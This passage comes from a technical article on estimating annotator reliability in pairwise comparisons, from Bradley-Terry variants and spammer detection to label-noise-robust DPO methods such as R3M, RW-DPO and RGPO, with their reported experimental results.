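$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

The numerator is positive if the annotator mostly chose the higher-scoring responses, and negative if they mostly chose the lower-scoring ones. Given the reliabilities, the best scores solve a set of linear equations. BoRaEM alternates between the two updates, then centres the scores on zero and rescales them to a standard size.

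In practice, a prior also pulls each $\beta$ towards zero. Suppose an annotator has made three comparisons between responses whose scores differ by 1, choosing the higher-scored response twice. With $\kappa$ close to its maximum of 1/4, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.67, and the prior reduces it to 0.29. After 300 comparisons with the same proportion of higher-scored choices, the prior barely changes the estimate. Like the squared penalties of Zhou and colleagues, the prior gives an annotator with little data an estimate close to a spammer's.

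Every annotator starts with a $\beta$ of 0.8, which favours the sign that the majority supports. Shejole and colleagues report that starting from negative values gives identical performance. By symmetry, though, negative starting values should reverse the scores, so their program presumably flips them back before measuring accuracy.

The estimates provably converge to a stationary point. A second theorem, that each M-step ends near its best possible solution, is much less useful in practice because it assumes scores between −0.1 and 0.1. With scores in that range, even the most reliable annotator would choose the better response at most 55% of the time. The algorithm rescales its scores to about ten times that size.

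### Results with real annotators

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | Face ages | Reading passages | Time on face ages |
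| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% | 138 seconds |
| Boltzmann model, gradient descent | 79.2% | 69.5% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% | 6.6 seconds |

On the face ages, modelling annotators adds only 0.2 percentage points. Spammers had already been removed from that data set using gold questions with large age gaps, so the remaining annotators may have differed little in quality. On the reading passages, Crowd-BT gains two points and does slightly better than BoRaEM. BoRaEM's main advantage over the other annotator models is its speed.

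Chen and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy, from 68.2% to 69.8%, on an earlier version of the reading data. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores lowered accuracy to 66.9%, probably because a three-to-two vote then counted as much as a unanimous one.

The results changed when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all annotators. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side, and others gave reversed answers. The Boltzmann methods were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT, while the plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate. The original annotators were still the majority even at 44%, so the experiment did not test the choice of sign.

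Aczel and colleagues found the same contrast when real annotators of different quality compared images from 28 compression models. They repeatedly resampled the annotators and checked how often each method identified the top model on an official leaderboard. With annotators who had passed vision and display checks, BBQ succeeded 99.9% of the time and a Bradley-Terry model without annotator quality 98.9%. With unscreened annotators, the figures were 61% and 24%, and an existing implementation of Crowd-BT reached 32%. All three methods produced about equally accurate full rankings, so BBQ's benefit was mostly in picking the winner. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells such evaluations and paid for the data collection.

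Modelling annotators can also make the scores worse. In simulations with no adversarial annotators, Shejole and colleagues found that the plain Bradley-Terry model was more accurate than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when 500 annotators had made only a few comparisons each. With so little data, errors in the estimated reliabilities reduced accuracy more than the weighting improved it.

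## What does a sparsity penalty assume about wrong labels?

A sparsity penalty can help when there is too little data to estimate every annotator's reliability well. It keeps most parameters at exactly a default value and lets only a few differ. The choice of default is an assumption about where wrong labels come from. The assumption may be that each annotator is a spammer until the data show otherwise, that nearly all annotators are reliable, or that nearly all labels are right.

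The best-known sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda |x|$ to the loss for a parameter $x$ whose default is 0. The penalty increases by $\lambda$ for each unit $x$ moves away from 0, so $x$ stays at exactly 0 unless moving it reduces the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit. Squared penalties don't have this effect because they barely increase near 0.

### Spammers by default

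Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, designed a method for crowds made up mostly of spammers. On a yes-or-no task, let $\alpha$ be an annotator's probability of answering "yes" when the true label is "yes", and $\beta$ the probability of answering "no" when it is "no". A spammer's answers don't depend on the true label, so $\alpha = 1 - \beta$. The method scores each annotator by the squared distance from this condition:

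$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

A perfect annotator scores 1 and a spammer 0. In the sentence-pair data, the good annotator from the first section scores 0.62 and the one who leans towards "no" scores 0.04. The rater who marks every website as innocuous scores 0 and the conscientious one scores 0.36, although the first has higher accuracy. Adversarial annotators also score well, because a model can reverse their labels.

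The method's prior makes low scores more probable:

$$P(\alpha_j, \beta_j) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{\lambda_j}{2} (\alpha_j + \beta_j - 1)^2\right)$$

If $\lambda_j$ is 0, the method is ordinary Dawid-Skene EM. If it is large, the prior pulls annotator $j$ towards being a spammer, whereas the pseudo-counts in earlier sections mostly pulled people towards being right. (The trace penalty also favours less reliable annotators, but its purpose is to stop a classifier from copying their errors.)

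Each annotator has a separate $\lambda_j$, which the algorithm estimates from the labels:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\delta_j}{(\hat\alpha_j + \hat\beta_j - 1)^2 + \sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ measures the uncertainty in $\hat\alpha_j + \hat\beta_j$, and $\delta_j$ is a correction factor that is close to 1 when $\lambda_j$ is large. If an annotator's labels are informative, the denominator is large, so $\lambda_j$ falls and the pull towards $\alpha + \beta = 1$ weakens. For a spammer, $\lambda_j$ rises, which moves the estimates closer to that line and raises $\lambda_j$ further. Once $\lambda_j$ exceeds a tenth of the number of items the annotator has labelled, the algorithm removes that annotator and re-estimates everything else. This removal, rather than an L1 penalty, produces the sparsity.

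In a simulation with five good annotators, 100 spammers and 100 items, the algorithm identified almost 90% of the spammers. Ordinary EM identified about 40%, but this comparison is unfair to EM because Raykar and Yu counted an annotator as a spammer under EM only if $\hat\alpha + \hat\beta$ was within 0.05 of 1. With 50 items in each class, that sum has a standard error of about 0.1 for an annotator who flips a coin, so the rule would miss most spammers even if the true labels were known.

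They also compared the accuracy of the estimated labels on real data:

| Task | Annotators removed | Raykar and Yu's method | Dawid-Skene | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird photographs | 11 of 39 | 91% | 90% | 76% |
| Sentence pairs | 12 of 164 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Order of events | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Tone of headlines | 1 of 38 | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Removing spammers hardly changes the labels, because Dawid-Skene already gives spammers weights close to zero. The practical benefit is that whoever runs the labelling learns which annotators to stop paying. In the simulations, the method was more accurate than EM mainly when spammers made up more than 70% of the crowd and there were few items. When one of the two labels was rare, majority voting seemed to do better than both methods.

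### Reliable annotators by default

The opposite default is that an annotator always reports the true preference. In Crowd-BT, from the previous section, $\eta$ is the probability that an annotator does so. If the current scores give probability $p_i$ to the annotator's $i$-th reported label, the likelihood of that label is $\eta p_i + (1-\eta)(1-p_i)$. A penalty of $\lambda \times (-\log \eta)$ is zero at $\eta = 1$ and grows as $\eta$ falls.

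Subtracting this penalty from the log-likelihood is the same as multiplying the likelihood by $\eta^\lambda$. This is equivalent to using a Beta($1+\lambda$, 1) prior, or to adding $\lambda$ imaginary correct labels and no wrong ones. The penalty is a special case of the pseudo-counts from earlier sections, but because it adds no wrong labels, it can leave $\eta$ at exactly 1.

A short calculation shows when it does. With the scores held fixed, the best $\eta$ maximises

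$$\sum_i \log\big(\eta p_i + (1-\eta)(1-p_i)\big) + \lambda \log \eta$$

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of $\eta$, so the sum curves downwards. Its maximum is at $\eta = 1$ if the slope there is zero or positive. The slope at 1 is $\sum_i (2 - 1/p_i) + \lambda$, so $\eta$ stays at exactly 1 when

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 2\right) \leq \lambda$$

A label with $p = 0.9$ contributes −0.89 to the sum, one with $p = 0.5$ contributes nothing, and one with $p = 0.1$ contributes 8. One label that the scores strongly contradict ($p = 0.1$) therefore offsets nine that they strongly support ($p = 0.9$).

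Suppose an annotator has given eight labels with $p = 0.9$ and two with $p = 0.1$. The sum is 16 − 7.1, or about 8.9. The estimate then depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty λ | Estimated η |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 8.9 or more | exactly 1 |

The same condition applies to the one-coin Dawid-Skene model with two labels. Suppose one annotator has accuracy $\eta$, and the class frequencies and everyone else's accuracy are fixed. The likelihood of the answers to item $i$ is then a constant times $\eta p_i + (1-\eta)(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that this annotator's label is right given the other annotators' answers.

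But in Dawid-Skene, annotators who disagree cannot all have the default accuracy of 1. If annotator 2 is always right and annotator 1 disagrees with them on even one item, then $p_i$ is 0 for that label, $1/p_i$ is infinite, and no penalty can keep annotator 1's accuracy at 1. In Crowd-BT, two perfectly reliable annotators can disagree because the model draws the true preference at random for each label.

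If EM starts at $\eta = 1$, it stays there, with or without the penalty, because the E-step treats every label as a correct report and the M-step then returns $\eta = 1$ again. This happens even if a lower value fits much better. In the example with ten labels, EM would stay at 1 although the best unpenalised estimate is 0.875. Starting slightly below 1 avoids the problem, as does updating $\eta$ with a gradient method.

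### A common ranking by default

A low $\eta$ in Crowd-BT means that an annotator often reports the reverse of the common preference. Someone can also depart from it by ranking the options differently, or by clicking the left button whatever is there. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, give each annotator $u$ parameters for both:

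$$y^u_{ij} = (\theta_i + \delta^u_i) - (\theta_j + \delta^u_j) + \gamma^u + \text{noise}$$

The answer $y^u_{ij}$ is 1 if the annotator prefers item $i$ to item $j$ and −1 otherwise. The common scores are $\theta$, the annotator's personal deviations from them are $\delta^u$, and $\gamma^u$ is a position bias, meaning a tendency to pick one side of the screen. The penalty is

$$\sum_u |\gamma^u| + \sum_u \lVert \delta^u \rVert_2$$

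The first sum is an L1 penalty on position bias. The second penalises the length of each annotator's vector of deviations, so it either keeps all of that person's deviations at zero or lets them all be nonzero. By default, an annotator follows the common ranking and has no position bias.

The algorithm starts with only the common ranking and gradually accumulates evidence about each annotator. An annotator's deviations become nonzero when the evidence passes a threshold, so annotators who deviate strongly and have made many comparisons get their own ranking first. If the algorithm ran long enough, every annotator would get their own ranking and the model would overfit. Xu and colleagues stop it when the model best predicts comparisons left out of the fitting.

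This model's prediction error was 22% lower than that of a model using only the common ranking when people judged which of two faces was older, 37% lower when they compared versions of a photograph, and 12% lower when they chose between universities. In the university data, the model assigned only seven of the 340 annotators their own ranking. Annotators averaged only 26 comparisons each, so some real differences probably went undetected.

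The position-bias estimates led Xu and colleagues to discover that the left button was the default choice on the labelling platform. In the photograph data, several annotators had chosen the left image every time, one of them in all 96 comparisons. Milder cases, such as an annotator in the face data who clicked the right-hand image 270 times out of 360, are harder to spot by eye.

The number of annotators the model flags depends on where the algorithm stops. A companion paper, *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), limits the share of flagged annotators who have no position bias. Its method adds an artificial counterpart for each annotator, with the same correlations with the rest of the data but no real effect. It flags an annotator only if they enter the model clearly before their counterpart, and it estimates the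 number of false alarms from how many counterparts enter first. In simulations with 50 biased annotators out of 150 and a target of 10% false alarms, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased annotators, and 10% to 13% of those it flagged were false alarms.

The original model uses squared errors, which are a poor match for yes-or-no answers, so *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) extends it to the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation where annotators had personal preferences, the common ranking alone mispredicted 31.0% of comparisons, the squared-error version 18.9% and the Bradley-Terry version 18.0%.

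A deviation from the common ranking can be correct. In the face data, the common ranking placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, while an annotator with an unusual ranking ordered the two correctly.

### Irrelevant features by default

Some sparsity penalties make no assumption about annotators. Izbicki and Stern (2013), in *Learning with many experts*, train a classifier from several experts' labels. The probability that an item's true label is 1 depends on its features $x$ through coefficients $\beta_j$, and the probability that expert $k$ is wrong about item $i$ is

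$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\alpha_k + \sum_j \gamma_j x_{ij}\big)}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the expert's precision and the $\gamma_j$ describe which features make an item easier. The method maximises the log-likelihood minus the penalty $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda \sum_j |\gamma_j|$. This penalty favours models in which most features affect neither the true label nor the difficulty of an item, so it can simplify the classifier. It does not directly favour any particular level of expert precision, because it leaves out $\alpha_k$.

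Their way of choosing $\lambda$ is useful more widely, because it needs no true labels. They measure how often the classifier disagrees with the experts on new items. If the classifier is wrong with probability $R$, the experts are wrong with average probability $\bar\epsilon$, and these errors are unrelated, the expected disagreement is

$$\bar\epsilon + (1 - 2\bar\epsilon) R$$

This rises with $R$ whenever the experts are better than chance on average, so the classifier with the least disagreement is also the most accurate. With experts who are wrong 30% of the time, classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% would disagree with them on 34% and 38% of labels. The more accurate classifier still disagrees less, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, so it takes more data to detect. Choosing the classifier with the least disagreement can fail if a classifier has learned the experts'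 shared mistakes, because copying those mistakes reduces its disagreement with the experts.

### One parameter for every label

Even with one label per comparison and no record of who gave it, a model can use a separate reliability $w_i$ for each comparison in place of the annotator's $\eta$. The condition for $w_i$ to stay at its default becomes $1/p_i - 2 \leq \lambda$, so the label keeps its full weight if the model gives it a probability $p_i$ of at least $1/(2+\lambda)$.

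Each new label from an annotator makes the estimate of their $\eta$ more precise, and if the comparisons overlap enough, the other annotators' labels provide a check. But a comparison's $w_i$ always depends on one label, however large the data set. There are also as many reliabilities as labels, so without a penalty the model could fit any label that contradicts the scores by treating it as flipped. The assumption that most labels are right makes estimation possible.

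Pooling an annotator's labels can also reveal errors too mild to detect individually. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 and an annotator has given 20 labels, each with a probability of 40% under the current scores. Each label adds 0.5 to the sum, which comes to 10, so $\eta$ falls below 1. A penalty on individual labels would leave all 20 unchanged, because it acts only on labels with a probability below 1/7 (about 14%). Label-level methods are better suited to occasional slips by many people, which barely affect anyone's overall reliability.

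### Capping the pull of a label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a label-level method called R3M. It adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the score difference in each comparison, with an L1 penalty. If $\Delta_i$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i) + \lambda |\delta_i|$$

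A positive shift explains why someone chose the response with the lower score without requiring the scores to change. For fixed scores, the best shift is

$$\delta_i = \max\{T - \Delta_i,\; 0\}, \qquad T = \log\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right)$$

When $\Delta_i$ is below $T$, the shift equals the gap $T - \Delta_i$. The loss is then a constant plus $\lambda(T - \Delta_i)$, a straight line in $\Delta_i$ with slope $-\lambda$.

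The slope measures how strongly a label pulls the scores towards itself. Without the shift, its size is $1 - p_i$, where $p_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)$ is the model's probability of the label. R3M caps it at $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a label with a probability of 1% has a pull of 0.7 instead of 0.99. A flipped label therefore does less damage, but it still pulls in the wrong direction, because the method never reverses a label. Similarly, Xu and colleagues (2018) mention that Huber's loss, a standard way of limiting the influence of outliers, is equivalent to squared error with a sparse shift for every observation.

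The same $\lambda$ sets both the cap and how many labels it affects, because the shift becomes positive when $p_i$ is below $1 - \lambda$. A mild cap of 0.7 affects only labels with a probability below 30%, while a strong cap of 0.1 affects every label below 90%, including many that the model agrees with.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the learned scores when the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the data set. The theorem sets the penalty to $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula above. Because a label's pull is always below 1, every shift is exactly zero and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound therefore shows that a small number of corrupted labels does little harm, but it doesn't show that the shifts help.

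Their evidence for the shifts comes from experiments in 2024. In simulated robot-control tasks with three kinds of labelling error, R3M did better than standard training in 26 of 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an early open language model, on human preference data with no added errors. Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, judged the results on 800 prompts. The R3M model's responses beat the starting model's 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these gains are modest evidence. Training with DPO, then repeating it without the suspicious comparisons, reached 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue.

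### RW-DPO

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) describes a method, RW-DPO, that can reverse a label as well as weaken it. RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which replaces $\eta$ in the Crowd-BT formula. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half removes the label's effect on training, and a weight of 0 trains the model on the opposite preference.

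The penalty is a function of $u_i = -\log w_i$, which is 0 for a fully trusted label:

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \leq a\lambda \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this a minimax-concave penalty. Near $u = 0$ it behaves like the earlier penalty $\lambda \times (-\log \eta)$, so labels that the model supports stay at exactly $w_i = 1$. The earlier penalty becomes infinite as the weight approaches 0, which prevents a complete reversal, but the minimax-concave penalty levels off at $a\lambda^2/2$, which makes one possible.

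RW-DPO alternates between updating the weights and training the language model. To update a weight, it first calculates the slope of the penalty at the current weight, $s_i = \max\{0,\; \lambda + \log(w_i)/a\}$. If $p_i$ is at least one half, the new weight is 1. Otherwise it is

$$w_i = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{s_i}{1 + s_i} \cdot \frac{1 - p_i}{1 - 2p_i}\right\}$$

A lower weight reduces the slope, so the weight can fall further in the next update. Some weights settle at an intermediate value, and others fall until the slope is zero, where the formula gives a weight of exactly 0.

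The table shows where the weights end up for fixed values of $p_i$ under two settings that Luo and colleagues used. The first is for fine-tuning a language model and the second for recovering flipped labels:

| Model's probability of the reported label | Weight, fine-tuning setting | Weight, flip-recovery setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0 |
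| 1% | 0.55 | 0 |

The fine-tuning setting never reverses a label, but at a weight of 0.55 it reduces a contradicted label's influence to at most about a tenth of its usual level.

The probabilities in this calculation come from score differences that RW-DPO divides by a robust estimate of their spread. It does this before updating the weights because a language model's score differences grow during training, so a fixed threshold would otherwise flag more and more labels.

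As in the models of annotators, reversing all the scores and replacing every $w_i$ with $1 - w_i$ gives an equally good fit to the labels. The penalty favours the version with fewer reversed labels. The algorithm also starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats every label as correct.

### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any method of this kind can achieve. Suppose the true score difference $d$ is known, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one before anyone sees it. The best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is then wrong with probability

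$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

The probability that an honest annotator picks the lower-scored response is 12% when the scores differ by 2 and 0.25% when they differ by 6. When the scores are close, honest annotators often pick the lower-scored response, so nobody can tell that choice from a flipped label.

Even the best method would misclassify about 49 of 20,000 comparisons if each had a difference of 6. Keeping the expected number of mistakes among $n$ comparisons to at most one requires a difference of about $\log n$, or 9.9 in this case. At that difference, an honest annotator would choose the better response 99.995% of the time. The theorem shows that differences slightly above $\log n$ are enough to recover every flip. It also shows that exact recovery becomes impossible as the data grow if a constant share of comparisons have differences below some fixed limit.

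The limit applies to recovering every flip. Two further theorems concern what RW-DPO can do short of that, when a fixed share of labels is flipped. They show that it learns the right direction for the scores, meaning the right ranking, and finds a share of the flips that approaches 100%. The theorems assume that:

- scores are weighted sums of a fixed number of features
- every label is either an honest report or an exact reversal of one
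- score differences grow faster than $\log n$ as data accumulate
- the first DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction
- the threshold for flagging a label shrinks towards zero.

None of the experiments uses a small enough threshold. A separate result covers the flip-recovery setting in the same simple model, but no result covers the fine-tuning setting or training a neural network in small batches. The error bounds also grow with each pass, so the theorems do not show that repeating the two steps improves the ranking.

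The assumption about the first fit can fail even when most labels are right. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, and the longer response is usually better. The labels are wrong only on pairs where the shorter response is better, but DPO would learn to prefer length from all of them, and RW-DPO would correct few of the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which their method stays near a wrong starting point.

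### Finding flips in simulations

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated comparisons with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random. The error in the estimated coefficients, relative to their true size, averaged 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for DPO. A much simpler method, which Copas proposed in 1988, averaged 0.385. It assumes that every label has the same probability of being flipped, which amounts to giving all comparisons one shared weight.

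Random flips mainly made the scores too small, without changing their order much. The error in the direction of the coefficients, which determines the ranking, was 0.378 for RW-DPO and 0.383 for DPO. When flips depended on a feature with a skewed distribution that was unrelated to the true preference, the errors rose to 0.566 and 0.591.

The advantage of separate weights is clearer when flips are easy to recognise. In another simulation, flips occurred only where an honest annotator would choose the better response at least 97% of the time:

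| Method | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that were flips | Error in direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.092 |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.095 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 0.111 |
| L1-penalised shifts, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% | 0.121 |
| One shared flip rate (Copas) | – | – | – | 0.093 |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.150 |

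PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published earlier in 2026, estimates the probability that each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. The shifts flagged a third of the correct labels, as we would expect when $\lambda$ is small enough for a useful cap. Dropping the worst-fitting labels worked about as well as RW-DPO here, but when the data had no flips, dropping labels gave a relative error of 0.722, compared with 0.178 for RW-DPO.

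Luo and colleagues chose each method's settings using the correct labels for a fifth of the comparisons. A real project would not usually have those labels.

### Fine-tuning a language model

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. A separate reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model beat one trained by DPO without added flips:

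| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO and rDPO correct for one overall flip rate but cannot identify which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true rate. cDPO treats each label as only probably right, while rDPO adjusts the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average.

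RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the number of flipped labels rose, even though the method flagged only about 30% of them and left the rest at full weight. It also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct labels. At the highest flip rate, half of the labels it flagged were correct.

The PLC-DPO results are further evidence that finding the flipped labels was not what mattered most. When 30% of labels were flipped, 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on them, no better than chance, compared with 51% for RW-DPO. The two methods still had almost the same win rates, and both beat DPO even when no flips were added.

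Faster training could explain part of this. DPO's win rate without flips rose from 37.8% after one pass through the data to 50.0% after two, so it was probably still improving. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had already reached 48.8% and 48.5% after one pass. Luo and colleagues did not test whether longer training would let DPO catch up.

With 30% of the training labels flipped, RW-DPO correctly predicted the preferred response in 61.2% of unflipped comparisons held back from training, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO, which had the lowest win rate. RW-DPO's better responses therefore did not come from predicting the annotators' preferences more accurately.

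## Does modelling annotators improve language models trained on human feedback?

Two recent methods, RGPO and RE-PO, estimate each annotator's reliability and use the estimates when training a language model on preference comparisons. On real human labels, both produced models with win rates a few percentage points higher than those of models trained with ordinary DPO. But neither method's experiments establish that estimating annotator reliability caused the improvement.

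### What preference data contain

Estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement requires several labels per comparison and a record of who gave each one. Few public data sets have both. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, each conversation had one participant, so no two people judged the same responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used four preference data sets, and in one of them most comparisons have only one label.

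MultiPref has both repeated labels and annotator identities, while HelpSteer2 has only the repeated labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators agreed in each data set:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 10,461 | about 12,000 |
| Labels per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotator identities | yes | no |
| Kappa, counting large disagreements more | 0.27 | 0.39 |
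| Comparisons with clearly conflicting preferences | 39% | 24% |

Both kappas are far below the 0.6 that annotation projects usually consider acceptable. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that even the two experts who judged each MultiPref comparison disagreed half the time. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where people agreed on almost 80% of 300 comparisons and language models agreed with each other on more than 90%, although language models tend to share mistakes.

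*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref's labels come from 227 people. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each comparison. Each person gave 184 labels on average, but some gave far fewer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) split the data by date and found that only 80 annotators had at least 50 labels in the earlier part and ten in the later part.

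Many of the disagreements reflect differing tastes rather than mistakes. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues read, differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. RGPO and RE-PO nevertheless assume that every comparison has a true preference.

### How developers screen annotators

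Published accounts describe screening annotators more often than weighting them. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was an influential early model trained on human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected its annotators partly by how well they agreed, whereas Anthropic did not in its work from the same year. Anthropic banned only a few people whose data were very poor, hoping that a large and varied crowd would be as good an investment as a smaller data set with more checking.

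The original release of HelpSteer2 filtered out comparisons with high disagreement instead of filtering people. In their study of gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe current quality control as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. In all these cases, every label that passes the screening counts equally.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by how consistent their own answers are. An annotator would score well by giving the same answer when a question is repeated later, when its wording changes and when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. This score would weight the annotator's contribution to the reward model's training loss. The method needs repeated questions, but different annotators don't have to label the same items. Its weakness is that an annotator who always picks the longer response would be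 perfectly consistent.

### Gold questions for preferences

Researchers can use gold questions to check annotators even when each comparison has only one label. In Liu and colleagues' test from the first section, 90 people recruited through the online platform Prolific each judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half of the people saw gold questions that looked like the others. The rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response. Anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

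| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, passed | Accuracy on the other seven, failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between those who passed and those who failed is 11 points for the ordinary-looking questions and 7 for the instructions. With 45 people per group and seven questions each, the 4-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of at least about 5 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that one type works better. The seven other questions also had clear answers, so we can infer little from the results about questions with less clear answers.

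Liu and colleagues also analysed how annotators respond to a bonus that depends on gold questions. If effort were fixed, the chance that a diligent annotator misses the bonus would fall exponentially as the number of gold questions $n$ grew. But annotators can choose their effort, and a more precise check lets them work less while staying just above the pass mark. To maintain the effort it wants, the company has to move the pass mark closer to that level. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a diligent annotator missing the bonus then falls only at the rate $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

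### RGPO

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) applies Dawid-Skene before training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treats each comparison as an item with three possible true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Each annotator's confusion matrix therefore has six free entries, which EM estimates without a prior.

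The method gives each comparison its most probable label and drops those labelled as ties, because DPO needs a preferred response. It then reduces each annotator's confusion matrix to a single reliability $q_j$, the average of the annotator's three probabilities of answering correctly.

The second step decides how much each remaining comparison should count. Leaving out annotators who voted for a tie, let $P$ be the share of the total reliability that belongs to those who chose the first response. The weight depends on the entropy of this split:

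$$s = 1 + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

The score $s$ is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The DPO loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weight. At the default setting of $\lambda = 1$, if the voters are equally reliable, the weights are:

| Votes for each response | $s$ | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
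| 2 to 1, with one tie | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |

An evenly split comparison still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. The annotators' reliabilities affect the weight less than the vote split does. If three annotators with a reliability of 0.5 outvote one with 0.8, the weight is 0.53, and if three with 0.8 outvote one with 0.5, it is 0.66. A unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 however unreliable the annotators are.

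Spammers also keep some influence over the weights in this second step, although Dawid-Skene ignores them when it estimates the labels. All three rows of a spammer's matrix are the same, so the three probabilities of answering correctly add up to 1 and $q_j$ is 1/3, about half the MultiPref average of 0.646.

### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, which also train directly on comparisons but use different loss functions. They fine-tuned two open language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the helpfulness labels in each data set.

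They used two benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests. Both compare the responses with those of older GPT-4 models. Each cell gives the win rate without RGPO and then with it:

| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
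| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
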